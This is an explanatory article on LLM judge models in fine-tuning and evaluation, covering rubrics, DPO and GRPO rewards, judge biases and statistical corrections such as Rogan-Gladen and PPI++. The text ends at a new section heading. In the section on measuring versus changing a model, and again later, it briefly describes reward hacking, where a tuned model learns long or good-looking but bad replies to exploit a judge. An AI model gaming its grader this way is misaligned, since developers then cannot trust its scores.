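# Judge Models in Fine-Tuning and Evaluation Workflows

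## What a judge model does in a fine-tuning loop

A judge model is a language model that grades, compares or checks another model's outputs. Developers use judges mostly where an answer has no single correct wording, as in summaries, advice or conversation. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular job. The model being trained is the tuned model (papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy), and a checkpoint is a saved state of it at one point in training. Developers can use a judge's verdicts to decide which examples enter the training data, which checkpoint goes forward, and whether that checkpoint replaces the model already in service.

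Suppose an online furniture shop fine-tunes a model to answer customer messages about deliveries, damage and refunds. The shop keeps 400 old customer messages as a fixed set of test prompts and never trains on them. In one, a customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a refund. The shop's policy allows a refund within 30 days of delivery if the customer sends a photo.

### Scores, preferences and rubrics

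The simplest verdict is a score for one reply. The judge receives the message about the cracked table, the assistant's reply and an instruction to rate the reply from 1 to 10. It returns a score, such as 7, usually with a sentence or two of explanation.

Alternatively, the judge receives two replies to the same message and returns A, B or a tie as its preference. If reply A offers the refund and asks for a photo, while reply B only apologises, a competent judge returns A.

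A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one at a time. The shop's rubric might have four criteria: the reply promises nothing outside the policy (weight 4), states the 30-day limit (3), asks for a photo (2) and is polite (1). The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so a reply that meets all but the photo criterion gets 8/10, or 0.8.

Pairwise preferences require many more judgments as the number of models grows. Comparing every pair of eight checkpoints on 400 prompts takes 11,200 comparisons (28 pairs), while scoring each reply separately takes 3,200 judgments. But single scores can miss small differences between two good replies. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that single scores are also likely to shift more than preferences if the judge model changes. A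 developer can also add a reference answer to the judging prompt. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve ten maths questions independently and then added its solutions to the judging prompts, the wrong answers it accepted fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

Rubrics seem to help most on questions of policy. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested a small judge, Qwen 3 4B, on RewardBench, a collection of pairs of answers in which the better one is known. On the safety pairs, the judge was right 95% of the time with a rubric, 84% with a plain prompt and 88% when it reasoned step by step first. On the reasoning pairs, it was right 79% of the time with a rubric and 96% with step-by-step reasoning. Judging a support assistant that must follow a refund policy is probably closer to judging the safety pairs.

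### Three ways to train the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate finished replies, which the developer supplies along with their prompts. Each training step raises the probability that the model gives to the next word of the reply. The developer uses a judge only before training, to pick out replies good enough to imitate.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs: for one prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. Training lowers the loss

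$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the tuned model, $\pi_0$ the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the tuned model widens the gap in favour of the preferred reply, and $\beta$ governs how close the model stays to its starting point. If a judge picked the preferred reply in each pair, its verdicts shape every training step, even though it issued them all before training began.

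Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning: the model writes its own replies, and a reward determines which of them training makes more likely. For each prompt the model writes a group of replies, the judge gives each one a score $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the reply that scored 8 more likely and the one that scored 4 less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so a judge can add two points to every reply without harm, because subtracting the mean removes them. Adding two points only to long replies does cause harm. The model learns nothing from four equal scores, which is why *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measured how often a judge gives the replies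 in a group the same reward.

### Once round the loop

The furniture shop's loop has eight steps, and the judge takes part in most of them.

| Step | The judge receives | The judge returns | Decision that follows | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select data | A past message with one reply, or with two | A score or a preference | Which replies to copy in SFT, or which pairs to use in DPO | Changes the model |
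| Train | With GRPO, a message and a group of new replies; otherwise nothing | A score for each reply | None by a person: the scores set the update | Changes the model |
| Save checkpoints | Nothing | Nothing | How often to save | None |
| Score checkpoints | Each checkpoint's replies to the 400 test prompts | A rubric score for each reply | Which replies pass, and so each checkpoint's pass rate | Measures |
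| Choose one | Nothing new | Nothing new | Which checkpoint goes forward | Measures, with a catch |
| Compare with the deployed model | Both models' replies to each test prompt, in both orders | A preference or a tie | Whether to release | Measures |
| Release | A sample of live conversations | Pass or fail | Whether to keep the new model or go back | Measures |
| Collect failures | Live conversations that ended in a complaint | The rubric items that the reply failed | Which cases enter the next round's data | Measures, then changes the model |

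Suppose the shop saves eight checkpoints and counts a reply as a pass if it scores at least 0.8 on the rubric. The best checkpoint passes on 312 of the 400 prompts (78%), and the deployed model passes on 296 (74%). The judge then compares the checkpoint's replies with those of the deployed model, which serves as the baseline model (the fixed point of comparison for win rates). It prefers the checkpoint's reply on 150 prompts and the deployed model's on 110, and it returns a tie on 140. With each tie counted as half a win, the checkpoint's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, is (150 + 70)/400, or 55%. The shop releases the checkpoint, but it doesn't yet know whether the four-point gain in pass rate is more than luck, or how many of the 312 passing replies a person would have passed.

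Airbnb runs a similar loop. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected annotations from 40 human support agents on more than 5,000 customer cases. A judge then filtered the annotations, removing 34.5% of the examples meant for the model that writes replies. After retraining, judges and answer keys scored the new models on curated test sets, and the models returned to service. When the team trained on the same batches without the filter, the overlap between the sources the model cited and those a human cited fell from 0.131 to 0.112, while helpfulness barely changed. In direct comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's reply in 60% of cases and the older model's in 33%.

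### Measuring a model and changing it

Developers use a training judge's scores to select training data or as the reward, so the scores affect the model's behaviour. They use an evaluation judge's scores to compare models, track them or decide whether to release them.

The same mistake does far more harm in training than in evaluation. Suppose the shop's judge passes long replies too easily. In evaluation, this raises the measured pass rate by some points but doesn't change the replies. If the same judge is used in training, it rewards length thousands of times, and the tuned model learns to write long replies. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors without improving its output.

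Two steps in the table are hard to classify as either measurement or training. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass rate doesn't change any weights, but it favours whichever checkpoint gains most from the judge's mistakes. Collecting failures starts as measurement and becomes training once the flagged conversations are added to the next round's data.

High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a grader will be good to train on. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a judge's scores to build preference data and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it with DPO. A reward model (a model trained to output only a score) had scored higher than the judge on the benchmark RewardBench 2. But in early experiments, models trained on the reward model's scores were significantly worse than those trained on the judge's, so the paper kept the judge.

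Developers differ on whether one judge may both supply the training reward and evaluate the tuned model. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o compared the model's factual answers with an answer key during training and returned a reward of 1 or 0. The same version of GPT-4o then graded the model on the benchmark SimpleQA. The paper warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers and so misdirect training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a judge with 3 billion or 20 billion parameters supplied the reward, and a stronger judge with 120 billion parameters only evaluated the results.

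### Why developers stopped counting words and paying graders

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. This works acceptably for translation, where good versions resemble one another, but badly for conversation. If the reference is "Your refund will arrive within five working days", the reply "Your refund will not arrive within five working days" contains every word of it but reverses the meaning. "You'll have the money back by next Friday" means roughly the same as the reference but shares no words with it. Zheng and colleagues called such metrics ineffective for open-ended questions.

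Human graders don't have this problem, but they are slow. At three minutes a reply, grading the shop's 3,200 checkpoint replies would take 160 hours, and grading one pass of GRPO over 5,000 prompts with eight replies each would take 2,000 hours. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons for five language-model judges of 2026. At those rates, 3,200 judgments cost about $1 to $23. They also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The typical language-model judge cost 37 times as much as a typed decision model.

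The study by Zheng and colleagues did the most to persuade people that judge models' verdicts were good enough to use. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to maths, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of comparisons, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

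Agreement also depended on how far apart in quality the two models were, ranging from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. This is a drawback for fine-tuning, because two neighbouring checkpoints are about as closely matched as two models can be.

### How well judges agree with people now

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reran MT-Bench with 21 judges in March and April 2026. Leaving out the comparisons that the human called a tie, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, about where GPT-4 stood in 2023. The study's preferred measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

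$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and the judges scored only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues put the gap down to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole of it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about a third, an 85% match would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest probably comes from the ties, which kappa counts and the match rate leaves out. On the same assumption, a kappa of 0.51 means that the best judge matched people on roughly 67% of all comparisons, hardly more than GPT-4's 66%.

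That is not much progress in three years, though people agree with one another so little on these questions that there may not be much room for improvement. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for the weakest judge to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. The figures may be on the low side because Norman and colleagues switched off the judges' step-by-step reasoning, which had raised accuracy by about ten points in the small judges that Jayarao and colleagues tested.

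Other recent measurements are consistent with the idea that a judge's agreement with humans depends as much on the question as on the judge model. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a GPT-5.6 judge sorted factual answers into three narrowly defined classes and agreed with human annotators on 92% of the answers. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge decided whether a response broke one given rule. It agreed with humans 86.7% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

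Judge models do worse on tasks that involve taste. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of code summaries, commit messages and code readability. Researchers usually compare a judge with the median of several human ratings, which is a steadier target than any one person's rating. The study gave humans the same advantage by comparing each rater with the median of the others. By this measure, the best judges from the original studies fell below the human level on all three tasks, and using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge brought no consistent gain.

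In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers preferred it 55% of the time. The same judging method had agreed well with people in the earlier study that introduced it, so close agreement with people on one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

### Order, length and style

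Researchers call a judge's systematic errors its biases. The oldest known is order bias, in which the order of the answers affects the verdict. In 2023, when Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. Recent large judges mostly no longer have this problem. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many verdicts changed after a swap, beyond those that changed when the same comparison was simply repeated. The figure was at most 6 in 100 for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Small judges can still have a strong order bias, even if their verdicts are stable when repeated. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts but had the strongest order bias of all 21 judges. Length bias now varies from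 model to model. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models preferred an answer padded to nearly three times its length, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested mark padded answers down, even when the padded answer is better. Style bias remains the least controlled. Given the same content as plain prose and with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type), four of Soumik's five judges chose Markdown in 73% to 97% of a 30-pair sample, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Emotional tone also sways the 2026 judges at least as much as it did those from 2024, and many judges favour text from models related to them.

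## Turning judge verdicts into a quality estimate

The furniture shop's judge passed 312 of the 400 replies from the best checkpoint, or 78%. Some of those 312 replies are bad, and some of the 88 that the judge failed are good. To estimate how many of each there are, the shop needs a calibration set, a collection of replies that both the judge and a person have labelled. The person's labels serve as ground truth.

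Suppose the shop had a person label 200 of the deployed model's replies, and the person passed 100 and failed 100. The judge passes 90 of the good replies, so its sensitivity is 0.9. It fails 70 of the bad replies and passes the other 30, so its specificity is 0.7 and its false-positive rate is 0.3.

### Why the accepted share is not the good share

Let $\theta$ be the true share of good outputs, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. An output can win the judge's approval in two ways: it is good and the judge recognises this, or it is bad and the judge misses it. The share that the judge accepts is the sum of the two:

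$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, half of them good. The judge accepts 450 of the 500 good replies and 150 of the 500 bad ones, so the model scores 60%. After training, 600 of the model's 1,000 replies are good. The judge accepts 540 of the good replies and 120 of the bad ones, so the score rises six points to 66%, although the share of good replies rose ten points.

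Rearranging the formula explains the shrinkage:

$$p = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

This is a straight line with a slope of 0.6. A model with no good replies would score 30%, and a perfect model would score 90%, so the raw score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two error rates as its running example and puts the crossover between the two at a true quality of 75%. There, the raw score is right on average, even though the judge is wrong about 15% of the individual replies.

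This kind of cancellation happens in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that matched recommended items to catalogue entries made 24 errors, but eight were false positives and 16 were false negatives, so the overall rate was only four points too low. If the mix of good and bad outputs changes, the errors no longer offset each other in the same way.

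### Undoing the errors

Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives an estimate of true quality:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 for screening tests. It turns the raw 60% and 66% back into 50% and 60%. For the shop, the best checkpoint's 78% becomes 80%, the deployed model's 74% becomes 73.3%, and the four-point gain grows to 6.7 points. The same formula works for win rates, with $\theta$ as the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model. For a rating scale, a table replaces the two error rates. It shows, for each correct rating, how often the judge gives each possible rating, and every cell needs labels.

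The denominator, $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, is Youden's J, which measures how well the judge separates good outputs from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. Because the correction divides by J, any error in the raw score grows by a factor of 1/J. At J = 0.6, an error of one point becomes 1.7 points, and at J = 0.1 it becomes 10 points.

The formula can also return impossible values. If the judge accepts 25% of a model's outputs and its estimated false-positive rate is 30%, the corrected quality is −8%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, so it could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero, and the study kept the raw rates as its main result.

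### Uncertainty from two samples

The corrected estimate is uncertain because the shop has tested a limited number of replies, and also because it has estimated the judge's error rates from a limited number of labels. With $n$ test replies, and a calibration set of $m_0$ bad and $m_1$ good replies, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

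The first term in the brackets comes from the test set and the other two from the calibration set. For the best checkpoint they are 0.00043, 0.00008 and 0.00058. Dividing their sum by $J^2 = 0.36$ and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 10.8 points, or 69% to 91%. The version that Lee and colleagues recommend adds a few imaginary observations to stabilize estimates from small samples, and gives 70% to 92%. An interval computed from the raw score alone would be much narrower, at 74% to 82%, but it is for the judge's acceptance rate and provides little information about quality.

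Having the judge score more test replies would not narrow the interval much. Even with an unlimited number, it would shrink only to ± 8.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on the case. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with an unlimited test set and the same error rates, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide. The judge in that example accepts 30% of the outputs, which makes the corrected quality zero, and the formula cuts off the negative half of the interval. At the shop's 80%, the variance formula gives about 560 labels for the same width. Choosing the mix of labels carefully helps a little. Their method uses a pilot of about ten good and ten bad labeled outputs to work out which error rate needs more of the remaining labels. With 134 good and 66 bad replies instead of 100 of each, the shop's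 interval shrinks from ± 10.8 to ± 10.3.

A correction based on too few labels can be worse than none. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes for calibration, and checked how often the estimates put all six in the right order. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores gave the right order in none of 100 random splits, and the corrected scores in 37. But with GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right in 86 splits and the corrected scores in only 46. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already nearly right, and the correction mostly added noise. When the calibration share rose to 40%, the corrected scores were right in 75 splits and the raw scores in 61.

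### Would the human labels do better alone?

If a person is going to label 200 replies anyway, the shop could have that person label 200 random replies from the new checkpoint and ignore the judge. If the true quality is 80%, this gives an interval of ±5.5 points, about half as wide as the corrected judge's interval.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a better quality estimate than the same number of human labels alone, assuming that the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and even then the judge does better only when true quality is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between answers, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

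For a single model, the Rogan-Gladen correction is usually a poor use of human time. With several checkpoints, it could save time because the shop can, in principle, label 200 replies once and apply the result to every later checkpoint. At three minutes a label, that single calibration takes 10 hours, while labeling 200 new replies for each of eight checkpoints would take 80.

### Prediction-powered inference

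A different method uses human labels and judge verdicts together. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's score on the large test set, then subtracts the judge's average error on a small labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = p_{\mathrm{test}} - (p_{\mathrm{cal}} - y_{\mathrm{cal}})$$

where $p_{\mathrm{cal}}$ and $y_{\mathrm{cal}}$ are the shares of the labelled sample that the judge and the person pass. PPI doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all, so it never divides by J. Suppose a person labels 200 more of the best checkpoint's replies, picked at random, and passes 80% of them, while the judge passes 75%. The judge was five points too harsh on this sample, so its 78% on the test set becomes 83%.

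This puts full trust in the judge's verdicts as a guide to how the two samples differ. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human result and adds only part of the judge's information:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = y_{\mathrm{cal}} + \lambda\,(p_{\mathrm{test}} - p_{\mathrm{cal}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the person's. For the shop it is about 0.37, so the estimate is 80% + 0.37 × 3%, or about 81%. With a useless judge, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels, which is much safer than dividing by a number close to zero.

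| Method | 95% interval for the shop's checkpoint | Human labels for eight checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | ± 4.1, around the wrong value | 0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for all | ± 10.8 | 200 |
| Human labels alone | ± 5.5 | 1,600 |
| PPI | ± 6.6 | 1,600 |
| PPI++ | ± 4.9 | 1,600 |

Each row of the table follows from the published variance formulas with 400 test replies and 200 labels per calibration. Plain PPI does slightly worse here than human labels alone because the judge's errors add more noise than its verdicts remove.

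*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail verdicts and a large sample, no standard estimator using the same data has a smaller variance than PPI++, and that PPI beats Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The gap is widest for poor judges. In the paper's simulations, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 (J = 0.2) gave Rogan-Gladen intervals about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The paper also tests the methods on real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which gives almost no information about the win rate. For some pairs of models, the interval around the raw score did not contain the true win rate in any of 1,000 random splits.

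### When an old calibration can be reused

PPI needs labels from the outputs it is estimating. Suppose the shop calibrates on a model that gives good replies 50% of the time, and the judge overestimates that rate by ten points. The shop then trains a checkpoint that gives good replies 60% of the time, and the judge reports 66%. PPI with the old labels still subtracts ten points and reports 56%, because it doesn't account for the judge's average error shrinking to six points as quality improved. Rogan-Gladen with the same old labels gives the correct 60%.

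Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains unbiased when the calibration and test sets differ in true quality. In their simulation, the test set had a true quality of 50%, and that of the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two differed, but Rogan-Gladen was not. This result requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on both sets, and the simulation held them fixed by design. Lee and colleagues expect them to stay fixed in practice because developers use the same judge and prompt on both sets, but they acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this condition.

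Fine-tuning changes length and style all the time. Suppose true quality stays at 50% but tuning teaches the model to write bad replies that look good, so that the judge's false-positive rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4. (A later section explains why training against a judge tends to do this.) Of 1,000 replies, the judge now accepts 450 good ones and 200 bad ones, and the raw score goes from 60% to 65%. Correcting with the old calibration gives

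$$\frac{0.65 + 0.7 - 1}{0.6} = 58.3\%$$

The shop would report a gain of 8.3 points where there was none. The correction makes the false gain larger because it divides the extra five points by J as if they were real. New labels would give a specificity of 0.6 and a corrected figure of 50%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. If a developer corrects model A's score with error rates measured on model B, then with enough labels the error in A's estimate is

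$$\frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B}$$

where $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the differences in sensitivity and specificity between A and B. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ is to give unbiased answers from another model's labels, $\lambda$ has to equal 1/J, and the estimate is then exactly Rogan-Gladen's. In Fiedler's simulations, the true gap between two models was five points and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the first. Once its J on the second was 0.3 higher, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals missed the true gap more often.

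A shared calibration also has a limitation that is easy to overlook. For two models with the same error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. The correction therefore can't change which model comes first. It only stretches the gap, and if the raw scores have the order wrong, it reports the wrong order by a larger margin. (The improved rankings on Chatbot Arena must have come from estimating separate error rates for different models.)

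### A model comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote out their reasoning, and Fiedler removed the final answer letter. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the ground truth. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared calibration used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the deployed model and Gemma 3 a challenger with no labels yet.

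On the biology questions Gemma 3 was the better model, with 76.6% correct against Qwen's 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points. The estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
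| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

A developer relying on the shared calibration would have very confidently rejected the better model. The error came mainly from a difference in sensitivity, since Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma 3. The shared correction put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, less than a third of the true figure.

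PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and with Mistral Large its interval excluded the true value. Doubling the labels didn't fix this. Both judges' estimates depend on the same labelled third of the questions, so one unlucky split could explain why both overstate the lead. At a J of 0.09, though, Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate.

In biology, a developer could at least have detected the problem with a check Fiedler proposes, which is to measure J separately for each model and report the difference, ΔJ, with an interval. For both judges, the biology interval was far from zero. The maths questions are more worrying because the check would have missed the problem. The two models were practically level (Gemma 3 led by 0.3 points), Mistral Large had a respectable J on both, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared calibration still estimated that Gemma 3 was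 8.9 points behind, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0. PPI++ estimated the difference at −0.9 points, with an interval of −8.4 to 5.9.

A low J can also make single estimates inaccurate. On the law questions, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers, though only 33% were correct. Rogan-Gladen with Gemma 3's own labels gave an estimate of 2%, with an interval of 0 to 38%, while PPI++ gave 37%. The raw comparison between the two models was almost exactly right, but only because the judge overrated both by nearly the same amount.

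### How far the two papers disagree

Lee and colleagues show that an old calibration remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, while Fiedler shows that it can fail when the judge's error rates change. These results are mathematically consistent, but the papers differ over which change a developer should expect. The measurements support Fiedler. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that error rates varied with the models being compared. As a judge, GPT-5.2 had a J of 0.46 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.14 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure was estimated from fewer than 50 labels, so part of that gap is probably due to chance.

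Two checkpoints of one model are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the judge's error rates may well change less between them. But the differences in quality are also smaller. The shop would see the same apparent gain of 6.7 points if quality hadn't changed and the judge's sensitivity had risen from 0.90 to 0.955, perhaps because the new replies are laid out more clearly. Checking ΔJ wouldn't reliably catch this, because with 100 good and 100 bad labels for each checkpoint, the interval for ΔJ is about ± 0.15, nearly three times the change in question. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration.

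An old calibration is probably good enough for rough tracking during a run. A decision that depends on a difference of a few points requires labeled outputs from both models, and PPI++ makes better use of those labels.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting within each group and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) incorporates the judge's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, with a version for judges whose accuracy varies across outputs. Grouping by length can correct for a shift towards longer replies if the judge's error rates within each group stay the same, but it can't correct for a new kind of bad reply that is missing from the calibration set.

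### Testing a claim with a noisy judge

Sometimes the shop needs a yes or no more than an estimate. Suppose it will release a model only if fewer than 30% of the model's replies are bad. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts such a limit into one on the judge's verdicts. If exactly 30% of the replies were bad, the judge would fail 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 28% of them. The test subtracts a margin from this figure to allow for chance variation in the test and calibration sets. For the shop, a margin of 5.5 points keeps the risk of approving a model at the limit to about 5%, so the judge must fail fewer than 22.5% of the replies.

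The best checkpoint, with 22%, just passes. It would have failed a limit of 29%, even though its corrected estimate is only 20% bad replies. If humans had labeled 200 randomly chosen replies and found the same 20% bad, a test on those labels could have certified a limit of 26%.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test is more likely than one using human labels alone to approve a model that deserves it. This condition again depends on the judge's accuracy. In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies, their test did considerably better than human labels alone when the judge was good. Tests based on PPI usually did better still, though they reveal less about how the judge errs. None matched a version given the judge's true error rates in advance, and the paper calls this shortfall the oracle gap. The paper also warns against choosing the judge on the calibration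 set. The judge that looks best on those labels usually does so partly by chance, so its measured error rates are too low and the test approves too many bad models.

It is common but unsafe to check that a judge agrees well with humans and then run ordinary statistical tests on its scores, according to simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). For ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement did lower the risk, but a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings in about 37% of cases, against the intended 5%. Agreement measures mostly reflect random scatter, so a judge with little scatter and a slight bias toward one group of outputs will still agree well with people. With enough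 verdicts, that bias becomes statistically significant.

Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored the topics about equally ($p = 0.47$). The average of six judges agreed with the raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66 ("substantial agreement"), but the judges rated essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low. A standard test on the judges' scores found a difference between the topics ($p = 0.00019$). After a PPI correction with 30 labelled essays per topic, $p$ was 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test gave a false alarm 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

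### Working with few labels

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies PPI corrections to nine common tests (paired tests between two versions of a model come up in a later section). It reports no corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each model or condition. The benefit of adding a judge depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. With $m$ labels among $N$ outputs, the labels are worth about as much as

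$$m_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

labels without a judge. The shop's judge has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.34 at a true quality of 80%, so labelling 100 of the 400 test replies is worth about 134 labels. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, which for pass-or-fail verdicts corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. By that standard, many judges would save little human work on open-ended chat: none of those that Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran on MT-Bench reached a kappa of 0.6.

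The replies the shop labels must be a random sample from each model. Replies that drew complaints are easy to collect, but they are worse than average, and the judge may err differently on them. The shop must also not use the labeled replies to develop the judge. If someone rewrites the judge's prompt to fix its disagreements with the labels, the judge will seem more accurate on those replies than it is on the rest.

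Some standard methods give intervals that are too narrow on samples this small. Many developers compute intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times and seeing how much the result varies. Arawjo found that most versions of bootstrapping gave intervals that were too narrow with fewer than 100 test items, and recommends specific alternatives for each type of score. PPI also has trouble if the judge matches the person on every label in a small sample, such as all 30, because it then treats the judge as flawless and gives an interval that is far too narrow. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled replies for each model, one good reply that the judge fails and one bad reply that it passes.

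## Choosing between checkpoints and candidate models

To pick one of eight checkpoints using thousands of verdicts, a developer usually averages each checkpoint's scores, computes its win rate against a baseline model, or fits ratings to comparisons between many pairs of models.

### From verdicts to a ranking

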